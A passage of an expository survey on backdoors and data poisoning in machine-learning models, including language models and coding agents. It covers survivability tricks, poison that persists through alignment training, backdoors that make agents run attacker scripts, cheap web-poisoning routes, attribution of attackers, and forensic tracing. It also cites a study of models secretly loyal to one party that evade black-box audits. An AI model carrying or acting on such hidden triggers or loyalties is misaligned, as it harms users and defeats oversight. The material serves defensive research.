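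The victim may also try to remove a backdoor deliberately. *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies eight defences that repair a finished image classifier, for example by fine-tuning it on clean images or deleting suspicious units. These defences rely on triggered images activating the network differently from ordinary ones. The paper's method, Venom, adds a loss term that makes triggered images use the same units as ordinary images of the target class, so deleting those units also damages the model's normal accuracy.

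Venom raised the average survivability of eight attacks from 39.10% to 62.45%, and reduced accuracy on clean images by only 0.30%. Zhao and colleagues also count a backdoor as surviving when the defence removes it but ruins the model, so these figures differ from attack success rates. Venom requires control of the training loss, so extra access can make a backdoor last longer if the victim keeps the weights.

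Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, lists an attack in which the publisher prepares the weights so that the backdoor emerges after the user fine-tunes them. Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning might not reveal it.

### A trigger detector in the architecture

To put a backdoor in the architecture, Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a connection from the input image to a late pooling layer, which condenses the output of the layers before it. They changed that layer to detect a 3 × 3 checkerboard of black and white pixels. The detector reads the original image because the attacker can't predict what the earlier layers will compute after the victim retrains them.

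For each pixel value x, from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the detector computes (eˣ − 1)^α and (e⁻ˣ − 1)^α. It averages each over a 3 × 3 patch and multiplies the two averages. With α = 10, the first expression is about 224 for a white pixel and the second is 0.01. For a black pixel the two values are swapped, and for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0) both are 0. The product is therefore large only if the patch contains both black and white pixels.

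The layer adds almost nothing to the network's calculation for most ordinary images, but for a triggered image it adds numbers large enough to outweigh the rest. The detector has no trainable weights, so training can't adjust it. But if the detector often responded to ordinary images, the rest of the network could learn to cancel its effect, so the attacker needs one with few false alarms.

To test the backdoor, the researchers discarded the attacker's weights, which had been trained to classify everyday objects and animals, and trained the network on photographs of 12 celebrities. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was modestly lower than that of a clean architecture. Adding the trigger reduced accuracy to chance level, about an eighth of its value without the trigger, and the model labelled every image as Will Smith. The trigger had no effect on models that had previously contained a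 BadNets or handcrafted backdoor.

The attacker didn't choose the label "Will Smith" and couldn't have predicted it, because the disturbance enters a part of the network that treats all classes alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues write that an attacker who wanted to choose the label would need several triggers or an architecture whose connections differ between classes. In the face-recognition scenario of Chen and colleagues, this backdoor would help someone who wanted the system to fail, but not someone who wanted to pass as a particular employee.

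An architectural backdoor is also easier to find than a rule spread over millions of weights. A victim can reject any architecture with a direct connection from the input to a late layer, although many automatically designed networks are too irregular to inspect by eye. Not every architectural backdoor survives fine-tuning. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an algorithm to search for backdoored architectures, the only survivors used impossible pixel values as triggers.

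### Poisoned text under alignment training

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and then train it on smaller, curated datasets to make it helpful and safe. The second stage often includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers. An outsider who posts poisoned web pages can get data into the first stage but usually not the second.

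Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive SFT and DPO with clean data. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The attacker didn't know the victim's architecture or chat format, and couldn't choose where the poisoned documents appeared in the training order. The researchers counted an attack as persistent if it had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model.

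| Attacker's goal | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | yes | persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the user's private prompt | yes | persisted, and leaked more than a handcrafted attack on clean models above 1 billion weights |
| Comply with harmful requests | yes | no measurable effect on safety |
| Prefer a chosen product or state a chosen falsehood | no | persisted |

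The last goal involves no backdoor, because the poisoning affects everyone who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower poisoning rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Every model started from random weights, so these results also support the table's claim that poisoned data can infect one new model after another. They are weaker evidence about a complete change of architecture, because the five models were variations on a single design.

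The third attack's failure has more than one possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that safety training didn't remove them. In that experiment, the attacker could add a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, which an outsider who posts on the web can't do. But Zhang and colleagues pretrained on only about 5% of the full dataset, and their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. When given the trigger, the models often produced broken text instead of a refusal.

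Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder goal in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change the script at any time without modifying the model again.

They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. After SFT and DPO, they added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks. They compared two kinds of poisoned document:

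- **Demonstrations** are imitation chats in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command.
- **Declarations** are ordinary documents, such as manuals or notes on software changes, that state the rule connecting the trigger to the command.

They also compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some computers. For each prompt, they let the agent try 32 times and counted a success if at least one attempt included the command. The table shows the results for the largest model after all the training, as percentages of prompts:

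| Poisoned documents | File-path trigger | Rare-character trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 92.7 | 10.5 |
| Demonstrations | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The measure favors the attacker. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a score of 92.7% would mean that only about 8% of single attempts succeed, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. But an agent may meet the same trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

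When the backdoor was planted with declarations and triggered by a file path, DPO and reinforcement learning hardly affected it. Its success rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before SFT because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which agents receive instructions. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can overwrite, whereas declarations teach something the model treats as a fact, which clean training in tool use can leave uncorrected. They don't test this explanation directly.

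Lowering the poisoning rate sharply weakened the attack. With declarations and the rare-character trigger, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but only 1.4% of the time at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Without the trigger, the success rate at 0.0005% was 0%. Each result comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs can be large. The 20.0% is about twice the average of 10.5% over three runs at the 0.1% rate.

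The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of declarations with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase with size only for prompt leaking. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for poison that made models prefer one company to another. After SFT, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. These models were smaller than nearly all of those in the other studies, and the attack had no trigger, so the results may not be comparable.

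### A few minutes' control of a web page

Poisoned data can outlast the attacker's access to its source. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to exploit this.

Split-view poisoning affects image datasets that publish a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images. Users download the images themselves, perhaps years later. In the meantime, some of the websites' domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and replace the images. For two datasets of about 400 million and 750 million images, controlling 0.01% of the images would have cost $60. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no poisoned images, and searches of two datasets found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

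To measure the possible effect of poisoning, researchers trained a model on a private copy of a 400-million-image dataset in which they had poisoned 1,000 images, or 0.00025%. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. The attack targeted particular images and used no trigger.

The second method, frontrunning, requires only brief control. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which copies its articles twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a moderator later reverses it. Carlini and colleagues could predict the time of the copy to within about an hour, and about 32% of reversals took longer than that. Their cautious calculation, which allows for edits made too late to be copied or so early that they are reversed first, gave the 6.5% estimate for English Wikipedia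 that Souly and colleagues cite. Carlini and colleagues' median for the other languages was 8.2%. Limits on how fast one person can edit would reduce these figures in practice.

Dataset maintainers have partly closed the first route. Six of the ten datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool that discards images with the wrong hash. But the option protects only those who use it, and three large datasets were released without hashes after the paper first appeared. Checking hashes also discards many usable images. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and most of the mismatches came from harmless changes such as resizing.

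For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators have had time to reverse bad edits. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper records no change to the snapshots.

### What shortens a poisoner's reach

A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. It doesn't help if the file was already poisoned by then, so other defences have to keep poison out of the dataset.

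Graf and colleagues estimated how often poison in web comments would get through. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran them through a developer's usual processing. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the injected comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. The overall chance was

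0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The filters for length, repetition and similar features let through 28.8% of the pages. The English-language filters let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filters let through 47.1% of what remained. A further filter that removes duplicate documents made no difference, perhaps because it compares whole documents and a comment is only part of a page.

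Filtering therefore removes most of the poison, but an attacker can compensate by posting more. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues calculate that placing that many would require attempts on 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Posting on that scale could attract attention, though, and they simulated it without testing how websites would respond.

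The delivery route also affects whether poison reaches the training text. Poison in automatically placed advertisements almost never did, because crawlers don't extract the advertisements' main content.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. This removed the signal from the less natural strings, including those designed to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of the claims designed to change a model's beliefs survived. The declarations of Hu and colleagues are also ordinary prose, so filters for strange text or imitation chats have little to detect. Their main corpus would have contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, based on their figure of 2,500 at a rate 200 times lower. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave 5,000, which would greatly weaken the attack but perhaps not eliminate it.

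Refreshing the dataset can also limit how long an attack lasts. A developer who switches to a newer Wikipedia snapshot loses malicious edits that moderators have since reversed. Refreshing works less well against someone who bought an expired domain, since a new download fetches the poisoned image again for as long as the attacker owns the domain. The mixture of sources can change as well. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data in the corpus that Zhang and colleagues describe, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent corpus. The first figure is probably a share of text rather than documents, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker who relied on Wikipedia would probably have less influence on the newer corpus.

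### Can a data contributor outlast a trainer?

Suppose a victim trains five models in succession, each from scratch on the same dataset. An attacker who edits the first model's weights gets a 95% success rate on that model and 0% on the rest. An attacker who contributes poisoned data to the dataset gets 60% on all five. Summed over the five models, the data contributor's success rates come to 3.0 and the weight editor's to 0.95, which reverses their ranking by access to the first model.

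A trainer who can also write to the victim's dataset could leave the same poison there. That trainer could use the weights for the first model and the poison for the other four, for a total of at least 0.95 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.35. The contributor's advantage came from having the backdoor in the dataset, so an attacker with access to both the dataset and the weights does at least as well. The containment argument still holds once the set of actions includes what each attacker can do to later models.

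Whether a real trainer has that access depends on the arrangement. In their table, Li and colleagues list both the dataset supplier and the training platform as controlling the training set. But the platform receives a copy for one run, so any poison it adds disappears with that copy, and the victim still has the clean original. A supplier's poison stays in the dataset that the victim keeps.

When the training data come from the public web, a malicious cloud platform hired for one training run can also post poisoned pages, so it matters less that its contract covers only that run. A data contributor's advantage in persistence is more robust if the contributor has a private route, such as a job at the firm that labels data for all the victim's models. The labelling firm can't alter a run's loss or weights, as the platform can, but it can poison models that the victim later trains elsewhere.

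## Who can be blamed when a backdoor is found

The containment argument also depends on the same outcome being worth the same to both attackers. Suppose a trainer and a data contributor each add the same 250 poisoned documents to the same training set. The resulting models behave alike, but the trainer has more to lose if the victim finds the backdoor, because the victim knows who the trainer is and may know nothing about the contributor.

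A simple formula shows how this can reverse a ranking:

expected payoff = G − f × d × t × L

An attacker's expected payoff from a backdoor is G − f·d·t·L, where G is what the backdoor is worth to the attacker, f is the chance that somebody finds it, d is the chance that people then judge it deliberate, t is the chance that they then trace it to the attacker, and L is what the attacker loses by being blamed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that G = 10, f = 0.5, d = 0.8 and L = 100. A contributor with t = 0.01 can expect 10 − 0.4 = 9.6. A trainer with t = 0.5 who carries out the same plan can expect 10 − 20 = −10, and would do better to leave the data alone.

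If the trainer instead planted a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, f might fall to 0.01, which would raise their payoff back to 9.6. The comparison therefore depends on these numbers, and the containment argument isn't enough to decide it.

### What "stealth" leaves out

Researchers usually use "stealth" to mean something close to f. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, a method for making training more resistant to poisoning, describe a stealthy attack as one whose poisoned examples look like clean ones and carry correct labels. Deniability depends on d and t instead, and an attacker can do well on one of the three and badly on another.

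The compiler backdoor of Clifford and colleagues has a trigger that is too elaborate for testers to guess and could hardly have arisen by accident, so anyone who did find it would have little doubt that somebody planted it. If a film-review model approves of everything that mentions Ed Wood, testers might well notice, but they could easily mistake the pattern for a flaw in the training data.

The behaviour matters as well as the trigger. An agent that downloads a script from a stranger's website whenever it sees a certain file path doesn't look like the product of a biased dataset.

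If somebody links a correctly labelled picture to the backdoor, its contributor can still say that they uploaded an ordinary picture. A single wrong label proves little, since honest people often mislabel pictures. However, 250 documents containing the same odd string followed by gibberish would be hard to explain as an accident, even if nobody could say who wrote them.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

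A working trigger doesn't prove that there was an attacker. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) examined 54 models from trusted sources, 40 for images and 14 for text, all trained normally on clean data. They searched each model for triggers like those in published attacks, adjusting a candidate until it made the model assign inputs to a chosen class. They accepted only triggers that changed the input no more than the published attack did. Every model had at least one of these "inherent" backdoors, and they found 315 in total.

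A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the chosen class. The patch in a deliberately backdoored comparison model covered 4.6%. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made a clean model that rates film reviews misclassify 90% of the test reviews.

Backdoors that nobody planted seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the same dataset, and made a trigger for each. All three triggers were mostly blue, and each worked on the other two models between 81% and 96% of the time. A clean dataset can therefore produce the same backdoor in one model after another, as a poisoned one can.

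This makes it risky to accuse anyone on the basis of a scan. Three backdoor scanners reported 24, 53 and 65 backdoors in these clean models. A company that ran one of them on a model from an outside supplier might wrongly conclude that the supplier had planted a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a multi-year research programme for US intelligence agencies, also found that natural backdoors make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one.

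The type of trigger is still some evidence of whether a backdoor was planted. On 20 clean models trained on CIFAR-10, inherent patch triggers worked 88% of the time on average, but triggers that slightly warp the image, as in the WaNet attack, worked only 32% of the time. Tao and colleagues conclude that WaNet-style backdoors don't occur naturally. A warp that worked almost every time on a suspect model would therefore be better evidence of tampering than a patch that did the same. It would be weaker evidence than the poisoned files, because the search for inherent triggers might be worse at finding warps than patches.

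### Three suspects or ten thousand

In a hypothetical case, investigators know that one person deliberately planted the backdoor. Three employees could have altered the training run, and 10,000 strangers contributed data. Nothing else distinguishes the people within each group.

If the evidence shows that somebody altered the run, each employee has a one in three chance of being the culprit. If it shows that the backdoor came in with the contributed data, each contributor has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Now the company checks its account log and finds that the poisoned files arrived during one hour, when only five accounts were active. By Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance for each of the five becomes

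(1/10,000 × p) / (5 × 1/10,000 × p) = 1/5

where p is the probability of the files arriving in that hour if that person was the culprit. It is the same for all five and zero for everyone else.

| What the company knows | Suspects | Chance that each is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the training run | 3 employees | 33.3% |
| The backdoor came in with the data | 10,000 contributors | 0.01% |
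| The same, and the log leaves five accounts | 5 contributors | 20% |

The log makes each remaining contributor 2,000 times as likely to be guilty as before and removes most of their advantage over the employees. Even if there is a 10% chance that the log is wrong and the culprit isn't among the five, each of them has an 18% chance of being guilty.

The contributors were hard to blame because there were so many of them. A contractor at a labelling firm with five employees has as little access to the training run as an anonymous web author, but starts with a 20% chance of being the culprit. Someone who slips altered loss code into a public library usually does so under an account name that stays in the project's history.

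### Can a trainer hide among the contributors?

A defender of the strict hierarchy can reply that a trainer can add the poisoned examples a contributor would use to the dataset and blame the web scrape. Investigators would then find the same evidence a contributor would have left.

This reply is right about the evidence in the files but leaves out the list of suspects. In the earlier example of the school keys, Ana could open the library, so she is a suspect if a book disappears from it, whether or not she used her key. Similarly, a trainer who leaves their extra access unused is still a suspect, because they can't stop other people from knowing that they had it.

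Suppose the investigators find poisoned files in the dataset and think it equally likely that an employee or a contributor put them there. If the suspects are three employees and 10,000 contributors, each employee has a 16.7% chance of being the culprit and each contributor a 0.005% chance. The trainer would be as well hidden as a contributor only if the investigators suspected all 10,003 people equally, which seems unlikely when the company can question the three employees the same day. If the log then narrows the contributors to five accounts, and would look the same whichever group the culprit came from, each remaining contributor's chance rises to 10% and each employee's stays at 16.7%.

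A trainer has some ways to reduce the chance of being blamed. Someone who controls the training systems may be able to delete or forge the log, which an outside contributor can't do. A trainer could also post the poisoned data on the public web from home and wait for the scraper to collect it, so that accurate records would trace it to an anonymous page.

People become suspects when others know they had access. An intruder who steals a trainer's password has the same access to the run as the trainer, but the trainer is likely to be blamed first. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from hidden tampering, opens with a fictional attack in which foreign agents steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company. The agents learn how the company filters its data, then plant poison in public code repositories that is able to pass the filters. Despite their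 inside access, they poison the data as an outside contributor would, which also avoids tampering with the training run itself.

### From a wrong answer to the poisoned files

If the victim keeps the training data, a successful attack gives investigators somewhere to start. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built a system that takes one input that a model got wrong and finds the training examples responsible. It relies on the idea that removing innocent data shouldn't make the model less confident in the attacker's answer, whereas removing the poison should. The system works as follows:

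1. For every training example, it estimates how the model's last layer would change if the model hadn't learned from that example.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters according to these estimates.
3. It makes the model "unlearn" a cluster by briefly training it to give no preference to any answer on those examples, while keeping its performance on the rest.
4. If the loss on the attacker's answer doesn't rise, it discards that cluster as innocent and splits the remaining examples again. It stops when it can't split or discard any more.

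In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the loss on the attacker's answer was 0.09 before unlearning. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, was between 98.4% and 99.8%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the system flagged, was between 96.8% and 99.9%. In one attack, the examples it missed had contributed little to the attack's success. Removing them lowered the success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while removing the same number of poisoned examples at random lowered it by 1.02.

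Even at this precision, false positives could harm innocent people when the dataset is large. In the ImageNet test with BadNets, about 128,000 images were poisoned and precision was 99.1%, so the system would have flagged about 1,150 clean images. Thousands of flagged images from one supplier would be strong grounds for suspicion, but a single flagged image is very weak evidence against the person who uploaded it.

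Attackers who knew how the system worked could reduce its accuracy only by weakening their own attacks. In a face-recognition test, an attacker added 10,000 images to blur the boundary between clean and poisoned data. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21.0%.

These results apply only to attackers who poison data. Shan and colleagues exclude attackers with access to any other part of the pipeline, so the system isn't meant for attacks that edit the weights. An attacker who controls only the order of the batches leaves no altered file to find.

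The system can also help judge intent. If it can't discard either cluster in the first round, it attributes the wrong answer to something other than poisoning. It gave no false alarms on ordinary mistakes or on four evasion attacks. But those attacks alter one input at a time, so the test doesn't cover reusable triggers like those Tao and colleagues found in clean models. If a shortcut in honest data causes such a trigger, the system might trace it to honest contributors.

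Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts a wrong answer so that the system traces it to an innocent supplier. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, and they recommend that a person confirm any finding before acting on it.

More recent methods do similar work for language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a backdoor's behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. When 5% of 5,000 examples were poisoned, its method ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones almost perfectly. Methods that compare gradients did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar.

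Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, study code-completion models. Their attacker publishes code containing a backdoor and boosts its visibility so that developers will train on it. When a user reports a malicious completion, a separate language model describes the unsafe behaviour. The system then retrieves the training files most similar to the reported code, and the language model checks each for the same behaviour. The method needs no training gradients, which companies rarely keep.

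In most of the paper's tests, only 20 files in a set of about 80,000 were poisoned. A tool that wrongly identified even 0.1% of the clean files as poisoned would produce about 80 false positives, four times the number of poisoned files. Gao, Quan and colleagues also assume that users report honestly, which rules out false flags. They describe their question as "who planted the bug?", but their system outputs a list of files. Identifying a person from that list requires a separate record of where each file came from.

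Tracing a backdoor to its source is more direct in federated learning, because the server receives updates directly from participants. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying the participants behind a poisoned model. According to Gao, Quan and colleagues, methods of this kind typically assume that the server stored gradient information during training. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from storing this information for each participant.

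### What an audit of the training run can't tell

Other checks are aimed at the trainer. Clifford and colleagues describe proof-of-learning, which lets whoever trains a model prove that they did the necessary computation. Typically, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the batches used in between, and a checker repeats some of the steps to see whether the results match. Training-data verification uses similar records to show that the finished weights came from a stated dataset.

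A trainer who edited the weights by hand or altered the loss would have trouble passing a strict version of such a check. If a data contributor planted the backdoor, the trainer trained the model honestly and passes. The check confirms that the model learned from the dataset but doesn't show whether the dataset was clean. Clifford and colleagues note that proof-of-learning was designed to deal with model theft and distributed training, and that it wouldn't help detect their compiler backdoor, which is inserted after training.

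An audit can still clear an innocent trainer. In the example where half the suspicion fell on three employees, suppose an audit rules out all three, including the possibility that they altered the dataset before the run. Each contributor's chance of being responsible then doubles, from 0.005% to 0.01%, which still leaves them practically anonymous. The log narrowed the field much further, to five accounts.

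Tracing a backdoor to a contributor depends mostly on provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and who handled it. Shan and colleagues write that a developer can hold a supplier responsible only if these records are accurate and hard to alter, and they call this an open problem. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable data records, tamper-proof logs and programmes to catch malicious insiders.

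Insiders seriously weaken the assumption that the trainer is easy to catch. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. An insider who is one of three suspects faces less risk if the company has no reliable record of what each of them did.

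Keeping the training data also helps investigators find a backdoor. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to secretly serve a particular person or organisation. Auditors who could only query the models mostly missed the loyalty, even when they knew whom the model served, but monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned samples. A backdoor with an obvious beneficiary gives investigators a suspect, although a rival could plant one to frame that beneficiary.

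Few real cases are available to test these arguments. Writing in 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no public case of a backdoor attack on a production model. Banerjee and Aarne cite a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, used for training. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. The case is weak evidence of how well anonymity holds up, because he co-wrote the account they cite. The experiments above measure how well a tool finds poisoned examples or malicious participants, not how often investigators would name the right person or mistake an attack for an accident. The claim that contributors are hard to blame is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about the number of suspects. Shan and colleagues' claim that the risk of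 being caught would deter attackers is also plausible, but it too rests on reasoning.

### The cost of many accounts

Contributors can reduce their exposure by spreading the poison over several accounts, but this takes money and effort. The threat model in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's *Mithridates* assumes that an attacker's costs are roughly proportional to the amount of data they compromise, since the attacker has to create and maintain accounts or control devices and avoid moderators. Developers can add to these costs by limiting how much data they accept from each user. The paper doesn't estimate the price of an account.

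An attacker may need to poison so few examples that doing so takes little effort. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov audited one CIFAR-10 classifier and found that an easy test backdoor reached about half its full effect with only three poisoned images out of 50,000. Its trigger covered 5% of the image, and backdoors with smaller triggers needed more poisoned images. They also made models three to five times harder to poison, with a slight loss of accuracy, by choosing training settings with resistance in mind.

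Limits on each user also affect t, the chance of being traced. Suppose a platform accepts five documents per account, so that an attacker who wants to place 250 needs 50 accounts. If each account has a 1% chance of leading investigators to its owner, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

compared with 1% for a single account. The 1% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Investigators who notice that the accounts behave alike could also pool the clues from all of them, which would raise the chance further.

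Such limits work only where the developer, or the platform that supplies the data, can tell users apart. A scraper collects pages from the open web, where one person can publish 250 documents on a single site. An attacker who buys an expired domain, as in the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, needs no accounts on anyone else's platform. However, the company that sold the domain will have a record of the payment.

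## Threat models with several axes, and the case for a lattice

One attacker may control most of the training but know little about how the victim will test the model, while another may contribute a few files but be almost impossible to blame. A single rank can't capture these differences, so many researchers describe attackers along several axes. A few also define when one attacker counts as stronger than another on these axes.

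### NIST's list of capabilities

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For systems that make predictions, such as image classifiers, it lists six attacker capabilities. The last column of the table matches each one to a backdoor attacker.

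| Capability | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | add or change some training examples | data contributor |
| Model control | change the weights, or send malicious updates in federated learning | trainer, model poisoner |
| Testing data control | change inputs when the model is in use | whoever presents the trigger |
| Label limit | *can't* change the labels | clean-label poisoner |
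| Source code control | change the algorithm's code, including its random number generator and outside libraries | loss-code author |
| Query access | send inputs and see the answers | user of a public service |

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. They add that an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code, particularly when the victim outsources training.

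They treat knowledge as a separate dimension with white-box, grey-box and black-box levels, and cite Suciu and colleagues' FAIL model for finer distinctions within the grey box. Access and knowledge still overlap. An attacker who can read the data, code or weights without changing them may be able to mount a stronger attack.

NIST's list wasn't designed to rank attackers, and it would need two changes to do so. First, the "label limit" entry would have to become "label control", because a label limit makes an attacker weaker while every other entry makes an attacker stronger. Second, the categories would have to be narrower. A batch controller who tampers with the random number generator and the author of poisoned loss code both have source code control, so they rank as equal, although each can get past a defence that stops the other. Whether two attackers count as equal or incomparable therefore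 depends partly on how finely we divide the axes.

### Which combinations occur

Crossing several axes produces many combinations, and some may match no real attacker. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) cross the attacker's objective, knowledge and capability in federated learning and conclude that only two combinations matter for deployed systems. In one, the attacker can't see the shared model and poisons the participants' data in advance. In the other, the attacker sees the model and manipulates the updates during training.

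They also object to the numbers in earlier research, which assumed attackers who could compromise up to 25% of the participants. For a keyboard app with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. In their own tests, the data poisoner had 0.1% of the participants and the model poisoner had 0.01%. The table shows the shared model's accuracy, in percent, when the server simply averaged the updates:

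| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy and planted no backdoor, so the numbers don't carry over directly to backdoors. But the comparison shows that a strict ranking can depend on how many participants each attacker has. If both attackers have the same participants, the model poisoner has more knowledge and control, so it ranks higher. When the data poisoner has ten times as many participants, each attacker is ahead on one axis, and neither dominates the other. The model poisoner still did more damage on all three datasets, so two attackers with incomparable powers can have clearly different results on a particular task.

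Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked practitioners what outsiders can actually reach. In 2023 they surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Four of the questions asked whether a third party could access the training data, submit inputs, access the model itself and see its outputs. There are 16 possible combinations of answers, but six of them cover about 95% of the participants who answered all four questions:

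| What outsiders can access | Share of all participants |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Inputs only | 7.4% |
| Training data, inputs and outputs | 2.6% |
| Inputs, model and outputs | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |

These six combinations almost form a ladder. It starts with access to nothing and adds inputs, then outputs, then either the training data or the model, and finally both. Only one pair of combinations is incomparable, and the two together account for 4.4% of the participants. This is evidence for the ladder, since the combinations that would break it seem to be rare.

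But the four questions cover direct access, and attackers often insert backdoors indirectly. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could access the training data, and 4.7% said outsiders could access both training data and inputs. Yet among those who kept their training data closed, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, which someone else could have poisoned. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models. The four questions also leave out batch order, loss code and compilers, which many of the incomparable attackers exploit.

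Grosse and colleagues also found that few participants got between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, although attacks in 20 of the 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey altered that share of the training data. Most who gave a figure reported either less than 10% or more than 30%.

### Ordering attackers on several axes at once

Suppose we describe each attacker by a list of numbers, one for each axis, with higher numbers meaning more power or knowledge. Attacker A = (a₁, …, aₙ) is at most attacker B = (b₁, …, bₙ) if

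aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every axis i

In that case, B *dominates* A. If A is higher on one axis and B on another, they are incomparable.

For any two attackers, we can also construct a join and a meet:

- join = (max(a₁, b₁), …, max(aₙ, bₙ))
- meet = (min(a₁, b₁), …, min(aₙ, bₙ))

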